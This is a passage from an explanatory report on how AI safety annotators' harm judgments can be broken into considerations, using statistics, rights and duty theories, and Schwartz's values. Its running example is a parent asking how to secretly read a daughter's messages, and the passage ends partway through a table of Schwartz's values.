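# Moral foundations, Schwartz values and rights-based theories in the analysis of harm judgments

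## What a harm judgment is and why researchers break it into parts

A harm judgment is a person's verdict on or rating of how harmful an act, a text or a request is. Judges, content moderators and parents regularly make such judgments. Companies that build AI systems now collect them in bulk. They write a policy on what counts as harmful, pay people called annotators to apply it to thousands of texts, and use the answers to train and test their models. Annotators often disagree, and much of the work in AI safety is aimed at finding out what the disagreement consists of. This work draws on philosophers' long-running arguments about which rights people hold and what duties they owe each other. It also draws on psychologists' lists of values and moral concerns, including Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values and the moral foundations (care, purity and several more) of Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues.

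### One request, three raters

Suppose a parent asks an AI assistant how to secretly read their teenage daughter's private messages. An annotator has to rate the request from 0 (harmless) to 100 (as harmful as a request can be).

Nadia gives it 72. She pictures a fifteen-year-old writing to her friends, and besides the intrusion, she objects most to the parent planning to do it behind the girl's back. Tom gives it 15. He thinks the daughter is entitled to some privacy, but he pictures a frightened parent who suspects that an adult stranger is writing to her, and he thinks a responsible parent would look.

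Nadia and Tom both seem reasonable, and both could find support in a 2021 United Nations general comment on children's rights in the digital environment. Parenting for a Digital Future (2021), a blog at the London School of Economics, explains that under this approach children should enjoy their freedoms as soon as they are able to, while adults should keep protecting them until they are 18 from dangers they may not know about. Nadia and Tom disagree about how much privacy that leaves the girl.

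A third annotator, Irene, also gives the request 72, and she hardly thinks about the daughter. She gives that score mainly because the assistant cannot check whether the person asking is a parent, and the same instructions would work on a girlfriend's phone.

Now let the company ask only for "harmful" or "harmless", and let anyone above 50 on the scale answer "harmful". The dataset holds two votes to one, a majority vote turns them into "harmful", and whoever trains a model on the result has no way of knowing that Nadia and Irene agree more or less by accident. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a Strange Pic*, make this complaint about safety labels generally. Even schemes with sub-categories of harm, they argue, rarely capture why an annotator finds something harmful, or for whom. (For whom, in this case? The daughter, the friends whose messages the parent will also read, or a woman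 whom nobody has mentioned.)

To show the reasons behind a judgment, researchers replace the single label with a list of considerations, a weight for each, and a rule for combining them. Here is an example for the parent's request, with numbers invented for illustration.

| Consideration | How strongly the request involves it (0 to 1) | Nadia's weight | Tom's weight | Irene's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
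| The daughter's privacy | 0.9 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Deception | 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Protecting a child from danger | 0.5 | −10 | −40 | −10 |
| Use by a stalker or abuser | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Resulting rating | | 72 | 15 | 72 |

The rule here is a weighted sum. For Nadia it comes to 0.9 × 50 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.5 × 10, or 72. Breaking the judgment into parts is useful when the request changes. If the parent adds that the daughter knows about the plan, deception drops to 0 and the other numbers stay the same. Nadia's total falls to 40, so she would now answer "harmless", while Irene's falls only to 64. Nobody could have predicted this difference from their labels on the original request, which were identical.

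Irene may be following an if-then rule instead of weighing considerations, so that she judges a request harmful whenever the method would work on another adult's phone, whatever else is true of it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) fits both weighted sums and if-then rules to annotators' labels. Its models start from "safe" and let features count only towards "unsafe", on the ground that people can list what makes a text unsafe far more easily than everything that makes it safe. That seems reasonable for a text about explosives, but it would misdescribe Tom, for whom the child's protection lowers the harm rating.

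They also separate what a text contains from how anyone judges it. A feature records that the text mentions a weapon, and the annotator's weights then determine whether the mention makes the text unsafe. This works well for weapons but less well for "the daughter's privacy, 0.9", because choosing that number already requires someone to decide how much privacy a teenager should have from her parents.

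Some disagreements have little to do with values. Oesterling and colleagues separate three sources of disagreement. An annotator may misunderstand the task and rate the assistant's reply instead of the request. The policy may forbid "invasion of privacy" without saying whether that covers a parent and a minor. Or two people may understand both the task and the policy but disagree about what harms a teenager, as Nadia and Tom do. Better training would help in the first case and a clearer policy in the second, while the third calls for deliberation about whose view should count. An unclear policy is often hard to separate from a clash of values, because the company has to side with either Nadia or Tom to rewrite the privacy clause.

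Oesterling and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on asking annotators for their weights. Explanations take time and money, and people often can't say accurately why they made a decision, so they supply a reason afterwards. Researchers can instead infer the weights from ratings. They need many ratings, because countless sets of weights would give 72 on a single request. The requests must also vary, because nobody can separate Nadia's dislike of deception from her concern for privacy if the two issues always appear together.

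### Features of the text and features of the person

The second column of the table lists text features, which are numbers or labels that describe the request. The request's privacy score of 0.9, for example, is the same for every annotator, whatever they think of it. Annotator features describe the person judging the request, such as their age, whether they have children, and their score on a values questionnaire.

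Text features can explain why one request gets higher ratings than another, and annotator features can explain why Nadia tends to give higher ratings than Tom. Sometimes neither is enough alone. For example, parents might give the same ratings as non-parents on average but care less about a teenager's privacy and more about strangers online. When the effect of a text feature depends on an annotator feature in this way, statisticians call it an interaction. To find one, a researcher needs both kinds of feature for the same ratings, which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) set out to collect in *PLURIHARMS*.

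### Describing judgments and justifying them

Nothing so far settles who is right about the parent's request. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Morality* separates a descriptive sense of "morality" from a normative one. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Morality*, the normative sense refers to what actually is good or bad, while the descriptive sense refers to what people judge to be good or bad and how those judgments influence their lives.

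The normative claim that the assistant ought to refuse does not follow from the descriptive claim that sixty of a hundred annotators find the request harmful. It needs a further premise, such as that an assistant should do as most people would want. Someone who thinks the daughter has a right against being spied on will reject that premise, because others must respect a right even when most of them would rather not.

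Schwartz's theory and moral foundations theory are descriptive in this sense, while philosophical theories of rights and duties are mostly normative. The two kinds of theory share a vocabulary, which can cause confusion. Schwartz uses "value" to mean a desirable goal that holds across situations and guides a person's choices, so the term covers a cruel man's values too. A philosopher may use it to mean something worth pursuing whether or not anybody pursues it. Similarly, a text feature of "right to privacy, 0.9" means that the consideration bears on the request. It does not establish that the daughter has the right, or that her right outweighs her parent's worry.

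### The statistical terms

Most of the evidence on harm judgments takes the form of a few statistical quantities. Small invented examples are enough to explain them.

In a hypothetical example, five requests are scored 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 for how much they put another person's privacy at stake, and their average harm ratings are 40, 30, 50, 70 and 60, respectively. The BMJ's *Correlation and regression* defines correlation as association between two quantitative variables, assuming the association is linear. The correlation coefficient, *r*, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear association. In this example *r* is 0.8, since the ratings mostly rise with the privacy score but drop twice, from 40 to 30 and from 70 to 60.

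Regression finds the best straight line through the same points. For these five it is

rating = 34 + 8 × privacy score

and the 8 is the regression coefficient: each extra point of privacy at stake goes with 8 more points of harm. With several features the line becomes a weighted sum like the one in the table, and each coefficient gives the change in the rating that goes with one feature while the others stay fixed. Campbell and Shantikumar (2016), in *Regression and correlation*, add two warnings. Regression has a direction, so a researcher who predicts privacy scores from ratings will get a different line. And a statistically significant coefficient does not show that the feature causes the rating.

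The five ratings average 50, and their squared distances from 50 add up to 1,000. Their squared distances from the line add up to 360, so the line accounts for 640/1,000, or 0.64, of the variance. This share is called the explained variance, or *R*², and with a single feature it equals *r* squared. *R*² can be small even when researchers choose their features well. If nine tenths of the variance in a dataset lies between texts and one tenth between the average ratings of different annotators, annotator features cannot explain more than 0.10 of the variance without interactions.

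Factor analysis tries to explain the correlations among many items with a smaller number of unmeasured variables, called factors. Suppose people rate how important obedience, tradition, freedom and privacy are to them. If obedience and tradition correlate at 0.6, freedom and privacy do too, and every other pair is close to zero, two factors are enough to produce this pattern. An item's loading is the strength of its link to a factor. In the simplest case, the loading is the correlation between the item and the factor, and two items on the same factor correlate at the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.75 give a correlation of 0.6. Researchers can use the data to choose the number of factors (exploratory factor analysis) or specify the structure beforehand and test how well it fits (confirmatory factor analysis). In both cases they have to name the factors themselves, and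 one researcher may call the factor behind obedience and tradition "conservatism" while another calls it "respect for elders".

A questionnaire is reliable to the extent that its scores are consistent. Researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which rises as the items vary together:

$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\text{sum of the item variances}}{\text{variance of the total score}}\right)$$

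where *k* is the number of items. Three items with a variance of 1 each, all correlating at 0.5, give a total score with a variance of 6, and alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 3/6) = 0.75. By a common convention 0.70 is acceptable. Six items that correlate no better would reach 0.86, which is one reason why short questionnaires tend to look worse than long ones. A high alpha also leaves open whether the items measure what their author had in mind.

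Agreement between annotators needs its own measure. If Tom always rated 20 points below Nadia, their ratings would correlate perfectly and they would never once agree. For labels such as "harmful" and "harmless" one can count matches, but two people who guess will match now and then as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose Nadia and Tom label 100 requests and agree on 90. If each calls 50 requests harmful, 50 matches would be expected by chance, and kappa is 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. If each calls only 10 harmful, 82 matches would be expected by chance, nearly all of them "harmless", and kappa drops to 0.08/0.18, or 0.44, even though they still agree on 90 requests.

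A kappa of 0.44 is "moderate" and one of 0.80 is "substantial" on the scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. McHugh, in a guide for health researchers, thinks this scale is too lenient and puts little confidence in results with a kappa below 0.60, because when two data collectors record the same thing differently, only one of them can be correct. That reasoning does not apply to Nadia and Tom. A low kappa between them could come from carelessness or from a steady difference in what they care about, and kappa alone cannot show which. Giving Nadia the same requests again a month later would help, because carelessness would be a poor explanation if she repeated her answers.

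A questionnaire has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in different groups. The Association for Psychological Science's *Testing for Measurement Invariance* gives shame and guilt as an example of how this can fail. A widely used mood questionnaire counts both as negative feelings, but people in collectivistic cultures see them somewhat positively, as part of self-improvement. Researchers test for invariance in steps and usually stop at the first failure. Configural invariance means that the same items go with the same factors in every group. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and it lets researchers compare how a value relates to other variables in each group. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which means that people at the same level of a factor are expected to give the same answer to an item, whatever their group. Researchers can compare group averages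 only if scalar invariance holds.

Suppose people in two countries care equally about obedience, but in one of them politeness moves everyone's answer on a six-point scale from 3 to 4. The question then has the same loading in both countries but different intercepts, and comparing the averages would wrongly suggest that the countries differ by a full point in how much they value obedience. Putnick and Bornstein (2016), in *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting*, conclude that without invariance a construct may have a different structure or meaning in each group, so researchers cannot meaningfully test it across groups. The same caution applies whenever someone attributes a difference in harm ratings between two groups to a difference in their values.

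The rest of this report begins with the theories, starting with philosophical accounts of rights, duties and values. It then covers Schwartz's ten values and the evidence for their order, followed by moral foundations theory and its dispute with rival theories that trace moral judgment to harm or to cooperation. The next part describes how researchers break a text down into values, rights, duties and harmful effects, or label it with Schwartz values and moral foundations. The report then reviews attempts to predict harm judgments, first from annotators' moral values and then from text and annotator features together. It ends by assessing what the theories and the evidence support.

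## Harm described in terms of rights, duties and values

Nadia's rating of 72 for the parent's request presupposes some idea of what harm is, and philosophers disagree about that. Most start from a comparison, so that harming someone means leaving them worse off. Others think harm also involves wronging someone, so it depends on what people owe each other.

Two simpler cases show the difference between wronging someone and leaving them worse off. In the first, a man lets himself into his neighbour's empty house, sits in her armchair for an hour and leaves everything as it was. She never finds out. He has violated her rights, although nobody is worse off. In the second, a woman opens a bakery opposite an old one and wins half of its customers by selling better bread. The owner of the old bakery is much worse off, but the woman has not wronged anyone.

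### Harm as being worse off

The dominant account, which philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In Hanna's (2015) formulation in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if that person is better off in the closest possible world where the event doesn't occur than he or she is as a result of the event. The closest possible world is, roughly, the one that differs least from ours apart from the missing event. On this account, the new bakery can harm the old baker even in a year when his sales grow, if they would have grown faster without it.

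On this account, the trespasser does no harm and the new baker does a lot of harm. Whether the parent harms the daughter depends on what makes her life go well. If only her experiences count and she never finds out, she is unharmed, like the neighbour with the armchair. If getting what she wants also counts, she is worse off as soon as the parent opens the first message, because she wants her messages to stay private.

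The rating also depends on the baseline. Nadia might compare the secret reading with an evening on which the parent asks the girl who she is writing to, and Tom with one on which the girl goes to meet the stranger. They could agree about how each evening would turn out for her and still give very different ratings.

The account has trouble with preemption, where a second cause would have produced the same result if the first had not. Suppose the mother reads the messages at nine o'clock, and the father would have read them at ten if she hadn't. The daughter loses the same privacy either way, so the account implies that the mother did her no harm. The father didn't harm her either, because he never touched the phone. An AI company relies on this kind of reasoning when it calls a risky answer harmless because any search engine would have given the same instructions. The availability of the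 instructions elsewhere may show that a refusal would achieve little, but it seems a poor reason for calling the answer harmless.

Omissions cause the opposite problem. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin but then decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off without that decision, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, although most people would say that Batman only failed to do him a favour. De Villiers-Botha (2017), in *Harm* (a different paper from Hanna's), reports that Bradley considers the counterfactual account the most plausible available but fatally flawed, because of preemption and omissions. Bradley advised moral theorists to stop appealing to harm altogether.

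Adam Wingårdh thinks that ordinary cases are a bigger problem for the account than these special ones. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) outlines his argument that in most standard cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that he would not have been. If the parent had left the phone alone, the daughter might have had a pleasant evening or a miserable one, and perhaps there is no fact about which. If Wingårdh is right, there is often no answer for an annotator to find when working out whether a victim would have been better off.

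In *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, Unruh (2022) compares people with how they were before, rather than with how they would otherwise have been, and also counts being badly off as a harm in itself. This would help with the case of the two parents, since the mother's reading leaves the girl worse off than she was at eight o'clock, whatever the father was going to do. Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, drop the counterfactual test and analyse harm as a negative influence on well-being. All of these accounts still define harm by how well or badly someone's life goes, so none of them can easily explain what is wrong with the trespass.

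### Harm as a wrongful setback

In *Harm to Others*, Joel Feinberg (1984) defines harm for use in criminal law, and specifically for the harm principle, the view that preventing harm is a legitimate purpose of coercive legislation. By his definition, a person suffers harm when someone sets back his or her interests and does so wrongfully, in violation of the person's rights. Without the second condition, a legislature applying the harm principle would have to consider banning a new bakery because it took customers from an existing one. In a separate essay, Feinberg adds that only human beings can invade an interest, though bad luck or nature can defeat one. An earthquake therefore doesn't cause harm in the usual legal sense, even though it causes enormous harm in the ordinary sense.

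Under this definition, the new baker harms nobody. That result is useful for legislation, though it would surprise the old baker. The trespasser does no harm either, unless the neighbour has an interest in controlling who enters her house. But if interests of that kind count, almost every violation of a right will set back an interest, and the first part of the definition will exclude very few violations.

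In the parent's case, Feinberg's definition requires us to know whether reading the messages wrongs the daughter, and we can't find that out by measuring how upset she would be. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz went further, arguing, as Tahzib describes in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, that judgments about harm depend on earlier judgments about people's rights and duties. If so, we can't use the harm to show that the daughter has a right to privacy, because that right is what makes the reading a harm.

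Annotators can get caught in this as well. Told only to "rate how harmful this is", one of them might give the bakery 40 because a man loses his livelihood, and another might give it 0 because he has no right to his customers. Both would be following the instruction. (Psychologists who think that people judge acts by how closely they fit a template of harm are talking about perceived harm, which is a third thing again.)

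### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

If harm depends on rights, the kind of right matters, because people use the word for several different things. The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) distinguished four of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), philosophers widely accept his analysis but disagree over the details. Its best-known rule is that A has a claim that B do something, or refrain from doing it, if and only if B has a corresponding duty to A. The last column of the table applies the scheme to the parent's request. These labels are illustrative and not the output of a real system.

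| A has a | Meaning | What it implies for B | In the parent's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | B has a duty to A | Duty | The parent owes it to the daughter not to read her messages |
| Liberty (or privilege) | A has no duty to refrain | No claim against A's act | The parent may read them, and she has no claim that the parent refrain |
| Power | A can change A's or B's claims, duties and so on | Liability to the change | The daughter can give permission, which ends the parent's duty |
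| Immunity | B cannot change A's claims, duties and so on | Disability (no power) | The parent cannot give permission on behalf of the daughter's friends |

A liberty protects people less than they tend to assume, because it doesn't give others a duty not to interfere. In one of Hohfeld's examples, the owners of a shrimp salad tell a man that he may eat it, but they don't agree not to interfere. He wouldn't wrong them by eating the salad, but they can hold on to the dish without wronging him. Fair competition has the same structure. Two bakers each have a liberty to sell bread to the people in the street, but neither has a claim to their custom.

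The scheme handles the trespass equally well. The neighbour has a claim that other people stay out of her house, and the man violated that claim even if she never finds out. If she had invited him in, she would have used her power to waive the claim, and sitting in the armchair would have been fine.

Hohfeld's terms show that Tom's position on the parent's request is ambiguous. He may mean that the daughter has a claim to privacy against other people but none against her parents. He may mean that she has a claim against her parents, but they have a power to suspend it when she is in danger. Or he may mean that the parent violates her claim and the danger justifies the violation. The parent probably owes her an apology afterwards on the third reading, but it is hard to see what the apology would be for on the other two. None of this settles anything about her friends, whose messages the parent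 will also read.

Hohfeld's scheme doesn't measure how much harm is done. It classifies an hour spent in someone else's armchair without permission and an hour spent reading a girl's private messages the same way, as violations of a claim, and it leaves out the old baker's ruin entirely.

### What rights are for

Some positions in Hohfeld's scheme are plainly not rights. For example, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out that if a city council has no power to award you a pension, you have, by definition, an immunity against its awarding you one. Philosophers have two main theories about what these positions lack.

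The will theory holds that rights give their holders control over other people's duties. The recipient of a promise, for example, has a right because she can release the promiser from it. Hart called a right-holder "a small scale sovereign". The theory explains why consent matters so much, but it has difficulty with rights that nobody can waive, such as the right not to be enslaved, and with holders who can't exercise control, such as infants. Some will theorists reply that parents exercise an infant's control on its behalf. This reply is awkward when a parent wants to read a daughter's messages, because the parent would be both holding her right in trust and asking to set it aside. If the daughter is fifteen, a will theorist could say that she is old enough to decide for herself.

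According to the interest theory, rights exist to further their holders' interests. In Raz's version, a person has a right if they are capable of having rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason for holding someone else to be under a duty. The theory can account for the rights of infants and for rights that nobody can waive, but it has trouble with other cases. You may have a strong interest in the lottery paying out on your spouse's winning ticket, yet you have no right that it do so. A journalist has a right to protect her sources, but Raz grounds this right in the public's interest in an independent press. Frances Kamm objected that the journalist's own interest is then not sufficient to create the duty, although Raz's definition requires it to be.

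The interest theory is useful for analyzing the parent's request because both sides of the disagreement can be stated in terms of the daughter's own good. She has an interest in privacy and an interest in being safe from predators, and either might be enough to put the parent under a duty. Gopal Sreenivasan's hybrid theory fits a teenager even better. Under it, the holder of a claim has whatever degree of control over another person's duty best advances her interests. A girl of fifteen might have the final say over whether her parents read what she writes to her friends, but no power to release them from their duty to protect her against an adult who is lying about his age.

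Both theories also have to explain why rights seem to do more than add weight to one side of a decision. Ronald Dworkin described rights as "trumps", which override many ordinary reasons. This can't mean that every right is important, because some are trivial, such as the right to fill in a tax return in blue ink rather than black. Raz suggested, more modestly, that a right gives others an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If you have promised to check on someone's houseplants, not feeling like it no longer counts as a reason to stay home, although a medical emergency still would. A weighted sum has trouble representing this kind of exclusion. It can give the parent's idle curiosity a small weight, but someone who respects the girl's right would leave curiosity out of the sum altogether.

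### Duties without rights, and duties in conflict

Hohfeld's rule connects claims with duties that one person owes to another, but there are other kinds of duty. Affluent people may be morally bound to give some of their wealth to charity, though no particular person can demand it from them. A rich man who gives nothing would then do wrong without wronging anyone in particular, so there is no one to whom he could offer the apology and compensation that wronging someone usually calls for. A list of considerations that contains only rights would omit this kind of wrong.

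The philosopher W. D. Ross therefore began with duties. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, was arguing with Kant, who allowed no exceptions to duties such as keeping promises, and with G. E. Moore, who thought that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible. Ross's alternative was the prima facie duty, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls the most innovative element of his theory. An act is a prima facie duty if it has a feature, such as being the keeping of a promise, that would make it an actual duty if no other morally significant feature got in the way. He listed seven kinds, without claiming that the list was complete or final:

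- Fidelity: keeping promises, including implicit ones such as the undertaking not to lie that comes with entering a conversation.
- Reparation: making up for one's own earlier wrongs.
- Gratitude: returning the services that others have done for one.
- Justice: preventing or upsetting a distribution of happiness that doesn't match what people merit.
- Beneficence: improving the condition of others in virtue, intelligence or pleasure.
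- Self-improvement: improving one's own virtue or intelligence.
- Non-maleficence: not injuring others. Ross thought it more binding than beneficence, since people don't generally think it justifiable to steal from one person in order to give alms to another.

Ross's main argument against Moore is a numerical example. Suppose someone would produce 1,000 units of good for A by keeping a promise to A, and 1,001 units for B, to whom she has promised nothing, by breaking it. All other consequences are equally good. If only the total matters, she should break the promise. Ross thought that on reflection we don't believe this, and that only a much greater difference would justify breaking the promise.

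A utilitarian can reply that the other consequences are never equally good, because keeping a promise strengthens people's trust in promises and breaking one weakens it. Ross included these effects in the calculation. Suppose the effect on trust adds 50 units of good if she keeps her promise and subtracts 30 if she breaks it (the numbers are invented; Ross used *x* and *y*). Keeping it is now worth 1,050. If B would gain 1,081, breaking it is worth 1,081 − 30, or 1,051, and the utilitarian again has to recommend breaking a promise for a single unit of good. Ross then imagined two men dying alone together, so that nobody's trust would be affected, and asked whether a promise between them would stop being binding.

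The force of this argument depends on whether the reader shares Ross's conviction about promises. He admitted that he couldn't prove it, and he treated the convictions of "thoughtful and well-educated people" as the data of ethics, much as perceptions are the data of a natural science. A utilitarian may doubt that anyone's intuitions are reliable about a difference of one unit in a thousand, but the example of the dying men is harder to dismiss.

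When duties conflict, Ross advises studying the situation until one seems more pressing than the others. The right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. He finds no general rules for weighing duties, except that duties to keep promises, make reparation and show gratitude are usually very stringent. For the rest he quotes Aristotle, "The decision rests with perception." He compares judging an act to judging a poem, whose beauty can't be proved by adding up its good lines. The outweighed duty still creates an obligation. Someone who breaks a promise to help an accident victim acts rightly but still has to make it up to the person left waiting.

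An obvious objection is that this is hardly a method. Ross replied that Moore had the same problem, because anyone who recognises several kinds of good must also decide, without a rule, whether some amount of knowledge is worth more than some amount of pleasure. This reply works against Moore, but to someone who thinks only pleasure is good, Ross could say only that nobody can trace all the pleasures and pains that follow from an act, which shows that the calculation is difficult but not that it is wrong.

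Ross's balancing of duties resembles the weighted sum that researchers fit to harm ratings, but for Ross the force of a duty depends on the circumstances. A simple regression gives deception the same coefficient in every request, while a rater who follows Ross could care about promises a great deal in one case and very little in the next without being inconsistent.

Ross's list of duties handles the bakery case fairly well. Taking the old baker's customers is prima facie wrong because it injures him and prima facie right because it benefits them, and most people would think the benefit outweighs the injury. A rights theorist would say there was nothing to outweigh. The trespass fits the list badly, because Ross bases non-maleficence on the principle that we ought not to bring bad things upon others, and the man in the armchair has brought nothing bad upon anyone unless we already count the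 intrusion itself as bad. The daughter's privacy raises the same difficulty. Ross can more easily explain why the secrecy matters, because if the parent has let her believe that nobody reads her messages, reading them breaks an implicit promise. The duties that favour reading them are beneficence and whatever a parent undertakes by bringing up a child.

### Values without a common scale

Values, in the philosophical sense, are the broadest of the three vocabularies. The new bakery provides good bread and supports free choice, but it damages an old man's security. The trespass intrudes on privacy, and the parent's request involves privacy, trust, safety and a girl's growing independence. A list of values leaves out nothing important, but it doesn't show who has been wronged or what anybody must do about it. The charity case, which had no place in a list of rights, is easy to describe in terms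 of values, but it is much harder to explain in these terms why the trespasser owes his neighbour an apology while the new baker owes the old one nothing.

Philosophers disagree about whether all values reduce to one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, monists claim that there is only one ultimate value, and pluralists claim that there are several, which do not reduce to each other or to some "supervalue". Monism predominated in the history of philosophy, according to Blum, but only a few contemporary authors defend it.

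Pluralism becomes a problem for harm scores if the values are also incommensurable. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains that incommensurable things "lack a common measure", and complains that philosophers have used the word for a jumble of loosely related ideas. Two of these matter here: values may have no common unit, although we can still rank particular cases, or we may be unable even to rank the cases. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in *Incommensurable Values*, treat the difficulty of making comparisons as central to every interpretation of incommensurability.

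Pluralists don't have to accept either claim. Ross recognised several kinds of good and still assumed that goodness comes in definite amounts, though he doubted that we can measure them exactly.

Suppose Nadia has to say which is worse, secretly reading a girl's messages or locking the girl in her room for a weekend. Neither seems worse to her. If the two were equally bad, locking the girl in for one more hour would be worse than reading her messages, but Nadia still can't say that it is. So she neither ranks one above the other nor regards them as equal. Two ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 can't express this, because either one is higher or they are the same. If she has to rate both acts, she therefore has to claim more than she believes.

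The monist can reasonably reply that Nadia may be unsure, as someone can be unsure which of two distant hills is higher even though one is higher or they are level. According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism*, monist utilitarians must treat friendship, knowledge and other goods as valuable only insofar as they contribute to happiness. Privacy would then matter because losing it causes distress, and a harm score would be a rough estimate of lost happiness. The monist can also fairly ask how pluralists decide between privacy and safety without a common measure, since parents do decide between them.

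I find the first part of this answer, about uncertainty, more persuasive than the second.

A monist who reduces privacy to happiness has to conclude that an undetected trespass does no harm. The monist can't appeal to the fact that trespassing generally makes people feel unsafe, because nobody learned of this trespass. Ross's example of a promise between two dying men is similar, because breaking that promise couldn't weaken general confidence in promises.

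Even a pluralist can accept a harm score as a record of how strongly one person objects. Averaging Nadia's 72 and Tom's 15 to get 43.5 also assumes that a point on the scale means the same to both of them, which both pluralists and monists would have to argue for.

### One concern under three names

A researcher who wants to leave nothing out might use all three vocabularies at once, as Kaleido does. Kaleido is a language model that lists the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation. For the parent's request, such a list might contain privacy as a value, the daughter's right to privacy, and the parent's duty not to spy on her. These entries are illustrative, not Kaleido's output. It is unclear whether they are three considerations or one.

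By Hohfeld's rule, the daughter's claim and the parent's duty to her are the same relation described from different sides. *Rights Correlativity* distinguishes whether one explains the other from whether either can exist alone. On an interest theory, the parent has the duty because of the daughter's interest in privacy, so adding up the value, the right and the duty counts one reason three times.

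It is sometimes correct to add considerations together. Ross says that someone who has promised A a benefit has a general duty to do A good and a separate duty to keep her word, and both favour the same act. One way to tell when adding is correct is to ask whether one consideration could disappear while the other stayed. If the daughter willingly hands over her phone, her claim and the parent's duty disappear together. The value of privacy may remain, since Nadia could still think that a fifteen-year-old girl is better off with some secrets.

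Double counting can reverse a verdict. Tom's invented rating of 15 consists of 27 points for privacy and 8 for deception, minus 20 for protecting a child. Now let privacy appear three times, as a value, a right and a duty, with his weight of 30 each time:

3 × 27 + 8 − 20 = 69.

The verdict depends on how many names the list has for each concern. With a cut-off at 50, Tom's answer changes from "harmless" to "harmful", although he hasn't changed his mind about anything. If protecting the child also appears three times, as the value of safety, the girl's right to protection and the parent's duty to protect her, the total is 81 + 8 − 60, or 29, and his answer is "harmless" again.

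When researchers estimate the weights from ratings instead of setting them by hand, many different sets of weights may fit the ratings equally well. If the three privacy entries always have the same score, any three weights that add up to 30 give the same predictions of Tom's ratings, whether they are 10, 10 and 10, or 30, 0 and 0, or 50, −10 and −10. A researcher who read the weights as a description of Tom might conclude that he cares about rights and not about duties, and another might conclude the reverse. In real data, where entries are nearly but not exactly alike, small chance differences in the ratings can determine which entry gets the weight.

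Merging the three entries before fitting the model would restore a single weight of 30. It would also hide cases where the entries differ. When the daughter hands over her phone, for example, the right and the duty no longer apply, but the value may be as important as before.

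## Schwartz's ten values and their circular order

Psychologists have also struggled with lists that may give one concern several names. Milton Rokeach published a survey of 36 values in 1973 and thought they were unlikely to be reducible to fewer factors. Shalom Schwartz, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, sorted those values and many others into ten groups by the goal each expresses. He and Wolfgang Bilsky published an early version of the theory in *Toward A Universal Psychological Structure of Human Values* (1987), and Schwartz presented the ten values, with evidence from 20 countries, in *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992).

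### What counts as a value

Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. By this definition, security and independence are values, while thirst and a preference for blue ties are not.

Values are more general than norms and attitudes. Honesty can matter at work, in sport or among friends, whereas the norm that parents should knock on a teenager's door covers one kind of act, and an attitude to phone-monitoring software covers one kind of product. People also rank their values. According to Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, people consider most values at least mildly important, so their ranking is what characterises them as individuals. Knowing that Tom puts security ahead of independence tells us more about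 him than knowing only that he values security.

Values bear on harm judgments because people use them as standards. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, written for the European Social Survey, Schwartz argues that people judge an act good or bad by whether it helps or hinders the values they cherish, though they seldom do this consciously. In a 2022 restatement of the theory, Schwartz adds that people become aware of their values when a decision puts two of them in conflict.

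Most acts affect several values at once. In one of Schwartz's examples, going to church may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence while working against hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. How much each value counts depends on its relevance to the act and its importance to the person. For a harm rating, relevance would be a feature of the text and importance a feature of the annotator, and according to the theory the two should interact.

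Schwartz illustrates the trade-off with an experiment on 90 people in Israel. Each participant divided money with an unnamed member of their group, and cooperating meant giving up the equivalent of 20 cents so that the other person would get 80. Among those who rated benevolence above the median and power below it, 87% cooperated. In each of the other three value groups, including the one that rated both highly, only 35% to 43% did. The value groups averaged about 22 people, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that how much someone values benevolence isn't enough to predict even a small act of kindness.

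### Ten goals from three requirements

Schwartz derives the ten values from three requirements that all people and societies must meet: the needs of individuals as biological organisms, the coordination of social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. People turn these requirements into goals they can name and discuss. Conformity, for example, comes from the second and third, because people can't deal with each other smoothly or keep a group together unless they restrain impulses that might hurt others. Self-direction comes from an organism's need for mastery and from the autonomy that social interaction requires.

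The table lists the values in their order round the circle.

| Value | Central goal | Examples | Requirements it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | Creativity, freedom | Organism, interaction |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Daring, a varied life | Organism |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | Enjoying life | Organism |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | Ambitious, capable | Interaction, group |
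| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Authority, wealth | Interaction, group |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and oneself | Family security, social order | All three |
| Conformity | Restraint from acts that may upset or harm others and break social norms | Politeness, obedience | Interaction, group |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs and ideas of one's culture or religion | Humble, devout | Group |
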